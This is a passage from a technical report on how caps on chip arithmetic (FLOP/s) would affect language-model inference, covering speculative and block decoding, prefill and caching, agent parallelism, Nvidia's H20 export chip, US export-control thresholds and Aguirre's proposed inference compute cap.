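Let k be the number of tokens the full model checks in a pass and a the average number it gains, including its own. The pass takes 2Nk FLOP, where N is the number of active parameters. If the drafter has N_d parameters, the cost of each new token is

2N × k/a + 2N_d × (k − 1)/a.

Suppose the model with 70 billion 8-bit weights on one H100 uses a drafter with 1 billion weights, and the model gains three tokens for every four it checks. Checking then takes 140 billion × 4/3, or about 187 billion, FLOP per token gained, and drafting adds 2 billion. Each token therefore needs about 35 percent more arithmetic than in ordinary decoding.

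The stream speeds up from 48 to 138 tokens per second because it now produces three tokens every 21.8 milliseconds. Reading the full model's weights still takes 20.9 milliseconds of that time, and three passes of the drafter take the other 0.9. The compute the stream needs rises from 6.7 to roughly 26 TFLOP/s, which is still only about 1.3 percent of the chip's peak.

Checking takes longer than reading the weights once a cap has cut FLOP/s by a factor of b*/k, or 74 here, where b* is the crossover batch size of 295. The speeds below are in tokens per second for one stream with a short context.

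| Cut in FLOP/s | Ordinary decoding | Speculative decoding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 138 |
| 10-fold | 48 | 138 |
| 74-fold | 48 | 138 |
| 100-fold | 48 | 103 |
| 200-fold | 48 | 52 |
| 295-fold | 48 | 36 |
| 1,000-fold | 14 | 10 |

A cut of between 74-fold and about 218-fold reduces the speedup from speculation, but the stream never has to run slower than it would without speculation. Beyond that, speculation no longer helps and the operator would do better to turn it off.

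A smaller cut in FLOP per second is enough to slow decoding when drafts are longer. With 15 guesses, the model checks 16 tokens per pass, so a cap begins to slow it after an 18-fold cut. A drafter can also propose a tree of alternatives instead of a single continuation. Liu and colleagues tried trees of 21 guesses, three levels deep. The model then checks about 22 tokens to gain at most four, and by the same formula a 13-fold cut would slow it. The trees were slightly faster than a simple chain at batch size 1, but the advantage soon disappeared as batch size increased.

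The estimate of 138 tokens per second is optimistic because small drafters run less efficiently than their size suggests. In tests by Liu and colleagues, a 1-billion-weight drafter took about an eighth as long per pass as a 70-billion-weight model on four H100s. With that overhead, three tokens per pass would make a stream about 2.2 times as fast, not 2.9.

The guesses fill rows of the H100's matrix instructions that would otherwise be padding, so speculation may add almost nothing to the matrix work the chip actually performs. If padding already makes a single stream vulnerable to a threefold cut, short drafts hardly make it more vulnerable.

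### Why large batches lose the gain

With b streams, each pass checks kb tokens, so the batch reaches the arithmetic limit at b*/k streams. In the example, ignoring drafting time, speculation triples throughput up to 74 streams. The gain then shrinks, reaching zero at 221 streams. Above 295, the system produces a quarter less text than with ordinary decoding, because one checked token in four is wasted. A cap that cuts FLOP/s tenfold lowers these thresholds to about 7, 22 and 29 streams. On a chip with few FLOP/s for its bandwidth, such as Nvidia's H20, speculation helps over a similarly narrow range of batch sizes.

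Liu and colleagues measured the decline in the vLLM serving software on H100s. With Llama 3.1 8B, school math problems and three guessed tokens per pass, the EAGLE drafter raised throughput by a factor of 1.73 at batch size 1 and 1.21 at batch size 128. At 128 streams the model checks 512 tokens per pass, well past the crossover, so under the formula little of the gain should remain. The remaining gain may come from the KV caches, since speculation also spreads each read of them over several tokens.

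For Llama 3 70B on four H100s, the gain fell from 1.96-fold to 1.72-fold as the number of streams rose from 1 to 32. Liu and colleagues say that the larger model is already limited by arithmetic at these batch sizes. That seems inconsistent with the formula, because splitting a model over four chips doesn't change the crossover, and 32 streams with four tokens each come to less than half of it. Network delay or padding seem more likely causes.

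Agents can lose the gain sooner. In *AgentSpec*, Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026) ran a code-writing agent on Qwen3-8B. A newer version of EAGLE made it more than 2.5 times as fast at a maximum batch size of 1, but slower than ordinary decoding once the maximum exceeded 32. The model rejected 53 percent of the guesses. Wang and colleagues cut rejections to 26 percent by drafting only from earlier text of the same kind within the same task, such as using earlier tool calls to guess the next one. They estimate the room for guesses as the chip's arithmetic limit, in tokens per pass, minus the batch size. A cap lowers that limit and so leaves less room.

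Operators can switch speculation on and off as the load changes. *JS²* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures in advance the largest batch at which speculation still speeds up generation on a given model and chip, and switches it off above that size. Its scheduler also prioritises agents with few steps left, so that the batch shrinks sooner and the remaining agents can use speculation. Together these changes cut average task time by up to about half compared with the best existing methods. *EfficientRollout* applies a similar rule when a model generates practice answers during training. The batch is large at first, and speculation begins only when a few long answers are left. Under a cap, both systems would switch to speculation at smaller batch sizes.

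### Sparse experts and latent attention

Speculation requires reading more weights from memory in a mixture-of-experts model, because different guessed tokens use different experts. For Qwen3-235B, a pass over four tokens reads about 59 billion weights on average, compared with 22 billion for one token. The pass therefore takes 2.7 times as long, so if it yields three tokens, a single stream speeds up by only 12 percent. The extra reading also leaves more time for arithmetic, so a cap would have to cut FLOP/s about 200-fold, rather than 74-fold, before it slowed the checking.

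Speculation has performed better in measurements than this suggests. A pass that checks several guessed tokens takes less extra time than its memory traffic implies, and on fast multi-chip systems much of the time is delay that does not grow with the number of guesses. Erdil points out that speculation spreads both network delay and memory reads over several tokens, and estimates that it can double the speed of a large model at no extra cost. Abramovich and colleagues add that sparse models can keep the gains from speculation at large batch sizes, since these models rarely reach the arithmetic limit.

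The type of attention a model uses can make a single stream much more sensitive to a FLOP cap. In grouped-query models such as Llama 3, checking several guessed tokens at once reuses cache data that the chip has to read anyway, and the chip has plenty of idle arithmetic capacity for the extra work. DeepSeek's latent attention leaves almost no arithmetic capacity idle. *The economics of speculative decoding* calculates that DeepSeek-V4-Flash's basic attention operation on a B200 reaches the arithmetic limit at about 1.16 tokens per pass, so checking even the first guess adds nearly a full token's worth of attention time.

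For DeepSeek-V3 with 100,000 tokens of context on H100s, a cap starts to slow ordinary decoding once it cuts FLOP per second 8.5-fold. Speculative decoding that checks four tokens at once quadruples the arithmetic, so a cut of about twofold would be enough if the guesses needed no new experts. Extra experts take time to read from memory, which could raise that figure to at most about sevenfold. A fast agent working on a long task with such a model is therefore one of the few cases in which a mild cap slows a single stream. SRAM machines are another, because their crossover is only about five or six tokens and checking a draft of three guesses means processing four at once.

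### Filling several positions at once

Some models produce several tokens per pass without a drafter. A masked diffusion model starts with a block of blanks, predicts all of them together and keeps the predictions with the highest probability. It then runs another pass to fill more blanks, not necessarily in order, based on the tokens already in place.

In a pure diffusion model, every position can attend to every other, including later ones, so the keys and values of earlier text can change as later text is filled in, and a KV cache can only be approximate. In *Set Block Decoding is a Language Model Inference Accelerator*, Gat, Ben-Hamu and colleagues (2025) avoid this by using ordinary causal attention for finished text and letting positions attend to later ones only within the current block. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B to use both kinds of attention.

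With a cautious setting, the two models needed 3.0 and 3.2 times fewer passes on average. Qwen scored 37.2 percent on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, compared with 36.6 for a version trained the same way for ordinary decoding, and its score on a mathematics test fell from 86.6 to 85.0. With a less cautious setting, the models needed 3.4 and 3.8 times fewer passes but solved three and two fewer of the 30 problems on a competition mathematics test. The best LiveCodeBench score among the diffusion models listed for comparison was 30.9, from Google's Gemini Diffusion.

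These savings are in the number of passes, and Gat and colleagues only calculate their effect on time. In their roofline model, a block of 16 adds 0.4 percent to the time per pass for one stream on an H100, so a quarter as many passes should make the stream almost four times as fast. With 16 streams and blocks of 64, each pass would take 3.8 times as long, which would cancel nearly all the gain.

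Block decoding requires much more arithmetic than speculation. Every pass processes the whole block, and the first pass for a new block also processes the previous one to store its keys and values. If a block of 16 takes four passes, the model processes 80 positions to write 16 tokens, which is five times the arithmetic of ordinary decoding. On an H100 with 8-bit weights, a cap would begin to lengthen the first pass after a ninefold cut in FLOP per second and the other passes after an 18-fold cut. After a 59-fold cut, block decoding would be slower than writing one token at a time, while speculation in the earlier example still helped up to a 218-fold cut.

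By 2026, developers had also combined the two methods. *The economics of speculative decoding* describes DFlash, a drafter that fills in masked positions. The full model then checks each draft once instead of running over the same block several times, so the arithmetic per token is again close to k/a times the ordinary amount.

### Reading new input

During prefill, a single agent can fill a chip's arithmetic units without any special method. For n new tokens, the time is at least

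2Nn/C,

where C is the peak FLOP/s. If C halves, the wait before the agent can start writing doubles.

Suppose an agent opens 100,000 tokens of new documents with a model that has 40 billion active parameters out of 744 billion, like GLM-5. Processing them takes 2 × 40 billion × 100,000, or 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. Eight B200s could do this in 0.2 seconds at their combined 8-bit peak of 40 PFLOP/s. Reading all the weights once takes only 0.012 seconds, so compute limits the speed. A cap that halves the FLOP/s raises the wait to 0.4 seconds, and a hundredfold cut raises it to 20 seconds.

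Real waits are longer, because systems fall short of their peak and because the formula leaves out attention. In conventional designs, attention work in prefill grows with the square of the prompt length. For Llama 3 70B, it would add about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP at 100,000 tokens, nearly as much as multiplying by the weights. Operators can shorten the wait by splitting a long prompt over more chips, which adds FLOP/s. A cap on the whole cluster would limit that speedup too.

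### How much of the input is new

Agents rarely have to process their whole context from scratch. Each time a coding agent calls a tool, its next request contains the whole conversation so far plus the tool's result. If the system has kept the KV cache, it only has to process what was added. SemiAnalysis' *A Brief Overview of Agentic Workloads* explains that the cached share of each request tends towards 1 as a session grows.

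SemiAnalysis built a benchmark called AgentX from 393 Claude Code sessions recorded from its own staff. According to SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology*, the median request has 142,016 input tokens and 444 output tokens. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026) reports that a perfect cache could supply a median of 99.2 percent of the input tokens. For a typical input of 140,000 tokens, that leaves about 1,120 new ones.

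The next table gives the ideal prefill time, in seconds, for the same model on eight B200s, without attention.

| Cut in FLOP/s | 100,000 new tokens | 140,000 tokens, none cached | 140,000 tokens, 99.2% cached |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.012 |
| 2-fold | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.012 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 | 2.8 | 0.022 |
| 100-fold | 20 | 28 | 0.22 |

With so few new tokens, even prefill is limited by memory bandwidth. Together, the 1,120 tokens need nearly all the experts, and reading their weights from memory takes about five times as long as the arithmetic. A cap therefore doesn't slow prefill until it cuts FLOP/s about fivefold. The new tokens must also attend to all the cached text, which adds arithmetic that the table leaves out. Still, a tenfold cut would probably add little to the time a typical step takes, because writing 444 tokens takes about a second even at 500 tokens per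 second.

The typical step, however, understates prefill's share of the total arithmetic. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues recorded about 357,000 model calls by 43 developers using Claude Code and Codex. The median call had about 119,000 cached tokens, 875 new ones and 214 of output, which is close to the AgentX pattern. But their totals give an average of about 6,550 new tokens and 520 of output per call, because a few calls bring in much more text. Prefill therefore accounted for more than 90 percent of the arithmetic, excluding attention, even with caching.

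Much of this was text the model had processed before. The cache supplied 95.7 percent of all input, and Zhu and colleagues calculate that cache misses caused 3.8 times as much prefill as new input did. Most misses came after a person paused to read or type for so long that the provider deleted the cache. By the ideal formula, an agent that returns to 140,000 uncached tokens under a hundredfold cut would wait 28 seconds before writing anything.

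Heavy load also causes cache misses. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that when a B300 system served 384 sessions at once, about 92 percent of its input was already in the cache. That left about 8 percent to process, ten times the theoretical 0.8 percent.

A cap would make storing old caches more worthwhile, since reloading one takes little arithmetic. Quilici and colleagues cite a test in which a system reloaded the cache for 32,000 tokens from the host computer's memory in 0.32 seconds, while recomputing it took about 2.5 seconds. If arithmetic alone determines the recomputing time, a tenfold cut in FLOP per second would raise it to about 25 seconds and leave the reloading time unchanged.

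### Several attempts by one agent

An agent that tries several solutions at once, or hands parts of a task to parallel subagents, runs a batch of streams, so a FLOP cap limits the agent in the same way that it limits the throughput of many separate users.

Suppose an agent makes 64 attempts at a short problem, each 500 tokens long, with the 70-billion-weight model on one H100. Without a cap, all 64 finish in about 10 seconds, the same time as a single attempt. If a cap cuts FLOP per second tenfold, the chip can run only 29 streams at full speed, and the 64 attempts take about 23 seconds. After a hundredfold cut they take nearly four minutes, although one attempt on its own would still take 10 seconds. The agent could keep its speed by making fewer attempts, but its answer would be somewhat worse. How much worse depends on how often later attempts improve on earlier ones.

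Coding agents seem to work on a smaller scale. In AgentX, 175 of the 393 sessions used subagents, and the median such session launched four groups of subagents. SemiAnalysis selected only sessions with at most ten subagents running at once, so the data cannot show how common larger groups are. Ten ordinary streams would still fit within the 29 that a tenfold cut allows in the H100 example.

Parallel work and speculation multiply each other's demands. If an agent runs m streams and checks k tokens per pass in each, a dense model with short contexts starts to slow down once a cap has cut FLOP/s by a factor of

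b*/(mk).

Ten subagents that each check four tokens put 40 tokens through every pass, and on an H100 with 8-bit weights, cutting FLOP per second by a factor of about 7.4 is enough to slow them. Subagents also often start with a fresh context, so the system has less cached text to reuse and must do more prefill. The main agent usually waits for a whole group to finish, so one delayed subagent can hold up the task.

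In one common search method, a model writes several candidate next steps, a second model scores them, and the search continues from the best. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) examines a faster version, in which each path can continue without waiting for the others. With a nominal width of four paths, this version raised the average number of paths active at once from about three to six. The scoring model reads each candidate in one pass and generates no text, so all its work is prefill. A cap can therefore slow a search by limiting how many paths run at full speed, and by delaying the scoring when there is enough text to reach the arithmetic limit.

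## The H20, a chip built to a legal FLOP ceiling

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of AI chips to China partly by how much arithmetic a chip can do per second. When it tightened the rules in 2023, Nvidia responded with the H20, which has about a seventh of the H100's peak FLOP/s and slightly faster memory. The H20 is thus a close real equivalent of the capped H100 in the earlier calculations. In the best published test, eight H20s ran a single stream at about 70 percent of the speed of eight newer chips with at least 15 times their arithmetic capacity. The H20s fall much further behind in batched decoding.

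### What the export rules count

The rules score a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak rate in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. If a chip supports several precisions, the highest product counts. The H100 does 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 1,979 trillion at 8 bits, so its TPP is about 15,800 either way. TPP largely avoids the need to specify a precision, which a plain limit in FLOP/s has to do.

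The 2022 rules covered chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia then sold China the H800, which has the H100's arithmetic but slower links. In October 2023, the government dropped the condition on links and extended the controls to many chips with a TPP of 2,400 or more, and to some with a lower TPP, depending on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area. Within weeks, *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) reported that Nvidia already had samples of three new chips that fell just inside the limits on both measures. The H20 was the largest of them.

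*Together with SGLang* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists the specifications of both export chips. The TPP and crossover rows are calculated from those figures.

| | H800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak at 16 bits, TFLOP/s | 989 | 148 |
| Peak at 8 bits, TFLOP/s | 1,979 | 296 |
| TPP | 15,832 | 2,368 |
| Memory bandwidth, TB/s | 3.35 | 4.0 |
| Memory, GB | 80 | 96 |
| Link speed, GB/s | 400 | 900 |
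| b*, streams | 295 | 37 |

Each time, Nvidia cut the quantity that the rules limited and kept or raised the others. In the H20, it restored the link speed that it had cut in the H800.

TPP is closely related to the crossover batch size. In the formula b* = pC/(2B), p is the bit length divided by 8, so pC is TPP divided by 8. With the bandwidth B in terabytes per second, this gives

b* = TPP/(16B).

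For the H20, the crossover is 2,368 ÷ (16 × 4.0), or 37 streams. A limit on TPP alone therefore lowers the crossover but does not limit bandwidth, which sets the speed of a single stream. For a dense model with 70 billion 8-bit weights on one chip, the ideal single-stream speed is 57 tokens per second on an H20 and 48 on an H100. The maximum total across all streams is about 2,100 tokens per second on the H20 and 14,100 on the H100.

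Patel and colleagues wrote that the H20 would be more than 20 percent faster than the H100 in language-model inference. Its higher memory bandwidth alone would make it 19 percent faster, so their estimate is plausible for one stream or a small batch. It can't hold for large batches, where the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit before its bandwidth limit.

### One stream on H20s and B300s

The best test of single-stream speed comes from engineers at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company that runs H20s at large scale. They served a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters on eight H20s, using a later version of the chip with 141 gigabytes of memory. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* reported in August 2026 that the eight chips reached 271 tokens per second when serving one request at a time.

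For comparison, LMSYS's *DSpark in SGLang* (2026) reports 383.7 tokens per second on eight B300s. Both tests used SGLang, an open-source serving system, and DSpark, a speculative-decoding method that drafts a block of tokens at once.

| | H20, 141 GB | B300 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-stream speed on eight chips, tokens/s | 271 | 383.7 | 1.42 |
| Bandwidth per chip, TB/s | 4.8 | 8.0 | 1.67 |
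| Peak at 8 bits, TFLOP/s | 296 | 4,500 | 15 |
| Peak at the lowest precision, TFLOP/s | 296 (8 bits) | 13,500 (4 bits) | 45.6 |

LMSYS's ratio of 45.6 compares the B300's 4-bit rate with the H20's 8-bit rate, because the H20 has no 4-bit arithmetic. That ratio may be too high for this test. According to LMSYS's *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0* (2026), SGLang's method for small batches on these chips multiplies 4-bit weights by 8-bit activations, which probably runs at the 8-bit rate. Even with the lower ratio of 15, the H20s would have managed only about 25 tokens per second if arithmetic had limited the speed of both machines.

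By a rough estimate, arithmetic takes up only a small part of each pass. If the model uses 100 billion parameters per token, which is probably too many, and checks eight tokens per pass, each pass needs 1.6 trillion FLOP. Eight H20s at their 8-bit peak would do that in about 0.7 milliseconds. The whole pass lasted about 18 milliseconds if it yielded five tokens, as on the B300s. Attention and padding would add to the arithmetic, but they could add a lot before it filled the pass.

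Bandwidth doesn't explain most of the time either. Without speculation, the engineers got only 38 or 39 tokens per second from two servers, each holding half the layers. Each pass took about 26 milliseconds, with eight chips working at any moment. Those eight chips could have read about a terabyte in that time, which is more than the whole model at 4 bits, and one token needs only a small part of the model. Network and software delays must account for much of the remaining time. They may also be why the B300s' lead in speed is smaller than their lead in bandwidth.

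The ratio of 1.42 is approximate. The H20 figure is the best of nine context lengths. Speed was 213 tokens per second at 4,000 tokens of context, 271 at 256,000 and 183 at a million. Without speculative decoding, speed hardly changed between 8,000 and a million tokens, so most of this variation probably reflects how many guesses the model accepted. The B300 team's published profiling command uses prompts of 256 tokens. If the speed test also used short prompts, the H20's result at 4,000 tokens is the fairer comparison, and the ratio rises to 1.8, which is still close to the ratio of bandwidths and far from the ratio of FLOP/s.

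Better software can make a larger difference than this. In April 2026, LMSYS measured 199 tokens per second for the same model on eight B200s, which have about the same bandwidth as B300s. The H20s beat that speed four months later. The B200s made about 80 passes per second and averaged about 2.5 tokens per pass, while the B300s made 77 passes per second and averaged about five tokens. Nearly all of the B300s' gain over the B200s therefore came from producing more tokens per pass.

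The choice of model also helped the H20. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, like V4-Flash, compresses its context and does far less attention work than DeepSeek-V3. At 16 bits the H20 can do only 37 FLOP per byte it reads, while DeepSeek-V3's attention needs 242, so computing attention would take at least six times as long as reading the cache. The H20's ratio of FLOP/s to bandwidth is one-eighth of the H100's. A DeepSeek-V3 stream with 100,000 tokens of context starts to slow when that ratio is cut 8.5-fold, so the H20 is just short of that point. Speculative decoding would probably push such a stream past it.

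### DeepSeek-R1 on H20 and H100 servers

The closest comparison for batched work uses DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, which share an architecture. Zhang and colleagues, also at Ant Group, reported 16,500 input and 5,700 output tokens per second for each server of eight H20s, with inputs of 4,096 tokens. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reported 52,300 input and 22,300 output tokens per second for each server of eight H100s, but with inputs of 2,000 tokens. Shorter inputs require less attention work and smaller caches, which favours the H100s.

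The H100 team also tested inputs of about 4,000 tokens. Prefill reached 50,302 tokens per second and decoding reached 17,373, both about three times the H20 figures. The decoding result is partly simulated, because the team added dummy operations to imitate the extra attention work of speculative decoding and assumed that the model accepted 70 percent of guesses.

By bandwidth alone, the H20 would be faster than the H100 for a single stream, but its servers produce about a third as much batched text. That gap is much smaller than the 6.7-fold difference in FLOP/s, mainly because the H20s use a larger share of their peak. DeepSeek-R1 has 37 billion active parameters, so prefill at 16,500 tokens per second takes about 1.2 PFLOP/s, not counting attention. That is 52 percent of the 8-bit peak of eight H20s. By the same calculation, the H100s used 24 percent of their peak.

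The H100 team spread prefill over four servers, which adds communication, while Zhang and colleagues kept it on one. Zhang and colleagues also worked four months later, with better software. A cap that cuts FLOP/s by some factor may therefore reduce throughput by less than that factor, because operators were already wasting some of the capacity they lost and now have more reason to use the rest efficiently.

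Zhang and colleagues describe several such savings. To reduce the padding in Hopper's 64-row matrix instructions, they swapped the roles of the two matrices and worked in blocks of 32 rows, which raised throughput by about 8 percent with two or four streams per chip and about 2 percent with larger batches. They also moved attention to 8-bit arithmetic, which gained 16.9 percent with 56 streams per chip. The H100 team split each batch in two so one half could compute while the other communicated. On H20s this created so much extra padding that it helped only at batches of 64 or more, where each stream would have been too slow for their customers.

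Prefill needs a large share of the hardware. Ant Group runs two prefill servers for every two decoding servers, so half its chips only process prompts.

The company sells three levels of service on these H20s. Zhang and colleagues report total output, and dividing it by the batch size gives the speed of each stream.

| Service level | Streams per chip | Speed of each, tokens/s | Total per chip, tokens/s |
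|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 12 | 35 | 423 |
| Pro | 32 | 21 | 675 |
| Base | 48 | 15 | 714 |

Going from 32 to 48 streams slows each one by 29 percent and raises total throughput by only 6 percent, roughly what the formula predicts above the crossover. DeepSeek-R1 has 18 times as many parameters as it uses per token, so its crossover on H20s is about 37 × 18, or 670 tokens per pass for the whole group of chips. Sixteen chips share the model, so the crossover is about 42 tokens per chip. At the Max level, each chip checks three tokens for each of 12 streams, or 36 in total, just below the crossover. At the other two levels, each chip checks 64 and 96 tokens, well above it.

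### Deeper speculation on an H20

In the same H20 tests, the value of guessing depended on batch size. With one stream per chip, checking four tokens per pass instead of two raised output from 43 to 52 tokens per second. With 32 streams per chip, the same change lowered output from 675 to 554 tokens per second. Since 16 chips shared the model, even the smaller batch had 16 streams in total.

Zhang and colleagues list the same settings, one drafting step and two tokens, for both the 675 and 554 figures, which must be a mistake. Their service table also lists those settings for 675. The 554 figure almost certainly comes from three steps and four tokens, as in the comparison at the smaller batch.

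The acceptance figures support this reading. The model gained about 1.85 tokens per pass when it checked two and about 3.1 when it checked four. If arithmetic is the limit, output depends on the ratio of tokens gained to tokens checked, which falls from 0.93 to 0.78. The predicted loss is therefore 16 percent, and the measured loss was 18 percent. With three tokens checked, the predicted loss would be only 8 percent.

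At 32 streams per chip, a pass took about 88 milliseconds with two tokens per stream and 179 with four, so doubling the tokens roughly doubled the time. At one stream per chip, the same change lengthened the pass only from 43 to 60 milliseconds, and part of that increase came from running the drafter three times instead of once. The H20 still had spare arithmetic capacity at one stream per chip, but little or none at 32.

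### Batched throughput on DeepSeek-V4-Pro

The single-stream test compared the H20 with the B300, but the two chips' published batched results on the same model are hard to compare. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300* reports 71,955 tokens per second per chip when each user receives 50 tokens per second. That figure counts both input and output tokens, and it comes from the AgentX coding workload, where most of the input comes from the cache. The H20 figures count either output tokens alone or only the input tokens that the chips processed.

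A better comparison uses prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000, with nothing cached. An H20 running eight such streams produces 399 output tokens per second, or 50 per stream. Separate H20s do the prefill, at 564 tokens per second per chip for single prompts of this length and up to 1,056 for longer ones. Each request takes 10 to 17 chip-seconds, most of it prefill. The H20s process roughly 540 to 890 tokens per second per chip, counting input and output together.

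SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200* reports that a B200 handles 2,742 tokens per second on the same mix while giving each user 75 per second. That is three to five times the H20's throughput, and each stream is also faster. PyTorch's *Serving DeepSeek V4 on GB300 with SGLang* reports about 11,200 tokens per second per GB300 chip at 50 per user. If this figure also counts both input and output tokens, it is 13 to 21 times the H20's throughput.

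Much of the GB300's lead probably comes from its links, which connect 72 chips in one rack, while an ordinary B300 server connects eight. In the coding workload, SemiAnalysis finds that a GB300 processes about four times as many tokens as a B300 at 90 tokens per second per user. If the same factor applied here, the B300's lead over the H20 would be about three- to fivefold, similar to the B200's. The H20's lower FLOP/s reduces its throughput clearly more in batched work than in a single stream, though again by less than the 15-fold gap in 8-bit FLOP/s.

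Memory size accounts for some of this gap. With contexts of a million tokens, an H20 running one stream produced 67 tokens per second. After the engineers freed enough memory for four streams, it produced 177. Newer chips show a similar effect. In SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*, the B300 had 50 percent more memory than the B200 and kept about 43 million tokens in its main cache, compared with 22 million for the B200. That cache already held 91 percent of the B300's input, compared with 73 percent for the B200, even though the B300 was serving nearly twice as many sessions.

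Software changes quickly, so any exact ratio is temporary. Ant Group's improvements raised the H20's output 2.2-fold at one common setting. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports that B300 throughput on this model tripled in less than a week. The GB300's 11,200 tokens per second was five times its April figure, which did not use speculation. The teams also chose different prompts and settings. These differences could easily change a ratio of 1.4 or 3, but they seem unlikely to hide a 15-fold difference in single-stream speed.

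Operators can make up for slow prefill by adding chips, since the export limit applies to each chip separately. Sixteen H20s took 79 seconds to process a prompt of a million tokens, and 32 took 44 seconds. Ant Group preferred 16 chips for prompts of up to about 32,000 tokens, which don't contain enough work to keep 32 chips busy.

### From a FLOP limit to a bandwidth threshold

The H20 made the lack of a limit on memory bandwidth a policy issue. In April 2025, IFP, a Washington think tank, argued that the United States should stop a pending sale of about 1.3 million H20s to Chinese companies. IFP wrote that the controls dated from a time when inference mattered less to advanced AI, and that developers now used it to generate training data and to let models reason at length. It described the H20 as 20 percent faster at inference than the banned H100. That figure fits single streams, but in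 the DeepSeek tests the H100 servers produced about three times as much batched text as the H20 servers.

IFP suggested two ways to close the gap. The government could restrict any data-centre chip packaged with the kinds of high-bandwidth memory already under export control when sold separately. Or it could add memory bandwidth as a control parameter alongside TPP and performance density, which would make the limit easier to adjust.

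Shortly afterwards, Nvidia disclosed that the government required a licence to export the H20 to China, because of the risk that buyers would use it in a supercomputer. The requirement also covered other chips that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed. The government thus restricted a chip for its ability to move data, although its arithmetic speed was within the published limits. The government began to grant licences for the H20 that August.

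In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set a memory bandwidth threshold for licensing exports of advanced chips to China. The bureau, part of the US Commerce Department, had previously presumed it would deny these licences. It now reviews applications case by case if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. Both are far more powerful than the H20, so the rule loosened the controls overall, but a chip with low arithmetic throughput and very fast memory no longer qualifies on TPP alone.

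A chip at both limits would have a crossover of 21,000 ÷ (16 × 6.5), or about 202 streams, almost the same as the H200's 206. One such chip could run a single stream of the dense 70-billion-weight model at up to 93 tokens per second, compared with 57 on the original H20. The threshold doesn't limit how fast a stream can run on several chips together. Applicants must report a chip's link speed, but the rule sets no maximum for it.

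For each chip model, the rule also limits the combined TPP a company may export to China and Macau to half the combined TPP it has shipped to US customers. An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment to confirm the TPP, memory bandwidth, link speed and memory size.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's bandwidth threshold covers data moving between the processor and DRAM, the type of memory used in HBM, but not data moving within the processor, so it leaves out SRAM. The SRAM-only chip that Davies and colleagues modelled would have a TPP of about 9,000 and a DRAM bandwidth of zero, so it would pass both tests even though its memory bandwidth is 18 times the DRAM threshold.

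## How many streams fit under a cap, and what the cap counts

Under a cap of 10²⁰ FLOP/s, a developer could run about 2.5 million very fast streams if the law counts the arithmetic that chips perform, but only about 2,800 if it counts the arithmetic they could perform. Aguirre's proposal defines the inference rate by the computation behind each output, which is the first count, but then approximates it by the speed of the whole cluster, which is the second. In decoding, the two can differ by a factor of a thousand.

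### Aguirre's definition and his approximation

An appendix published by Keep The Future Human starts its accounting from the "compute causal graph" of an output, which contains every computation whose result, if changed, could have changed that output. This includes training and data preparation as well as inference. If some of the input came from another AI model, the graph extends back through that model's computation, stopping only where a person made a significant change to the input. Leaving out a computation requires a clear reason to believe it is independent.

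Aguirre calls the total FLOP in this graph the output compute. The inference compute rate is how fast that total grows between outputs:

inference compute rate = compute used to produce the next output ÷ time between the two outputs.

Training compute does not affect the rate, because the totals for both outputs already include it. If each token is an output, the rate for one stream in ordinary decoding is 2N times its speed in tokens per second, where N is the number of active parameters.

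The appendix does not specify whether an output is a token, a reply or an action, and the choice matters when an agent reads a long input. Suppose a model with 40 billion active parameters takes half a second to process 100,000 new tokens before producing its first output token. It computes at 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s during that half second, about 400 times its rate when it generates later tokens at 494 per second. Averaging over a whole reply would give a rate between the two.

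For a network running at a steady rate, Aguirre takes the inference compute rate to be approximately the cluster's total speed, by which he seems to mean peak speed. He estimates in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* that 1,000 H100s provide 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which matches the chip's dense 16-bit peak. He also gives 100 B200s as equivalent, probably because he mixed precisions. A B200 on NVIDIA's eight-chip board has a dense 16-bit peak of 2.25 PFLOP/s, so reaching 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would take about 440 of them.

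The approximation would be accurate if one stream kept all the cluster's arithmetic units busy. Prefill of a long prompt comes fairly close to that, but during decoding most of the arithmetic capacity is idle and a batch of streams shares the rest.

### Two counts at 10²⁰ FLOP/s

With GLM-5's 40 billion active parameters, each token takes about 80 billion FLOP, not counting attention. At 494 tokens per second, the speed TileRT reached on eight B200s, one stream executes

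80 × 10⁹ × 494 ≈ 4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

A cap of 10²⁰ on executed FLOP/s has room for about 2.5 million such streams.

The cap could instead count the chips' peak FLOP/s. The eight B200s that TileRT used for its one stream have a combined dense 8-bit peak of 3.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, so the same cap allows about 2,800 such sets, or 22,200 chips, and 2,800 streams. Counting only the FLOP/s actually used allows about 900 times as many streams, because each stream uses only 0.11 percent of its chips' peak.

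Neither count slows individual streams. Even the stricter count allows 2,800 agents, each writing about 70 times as fast as Aguirre assumes people think.

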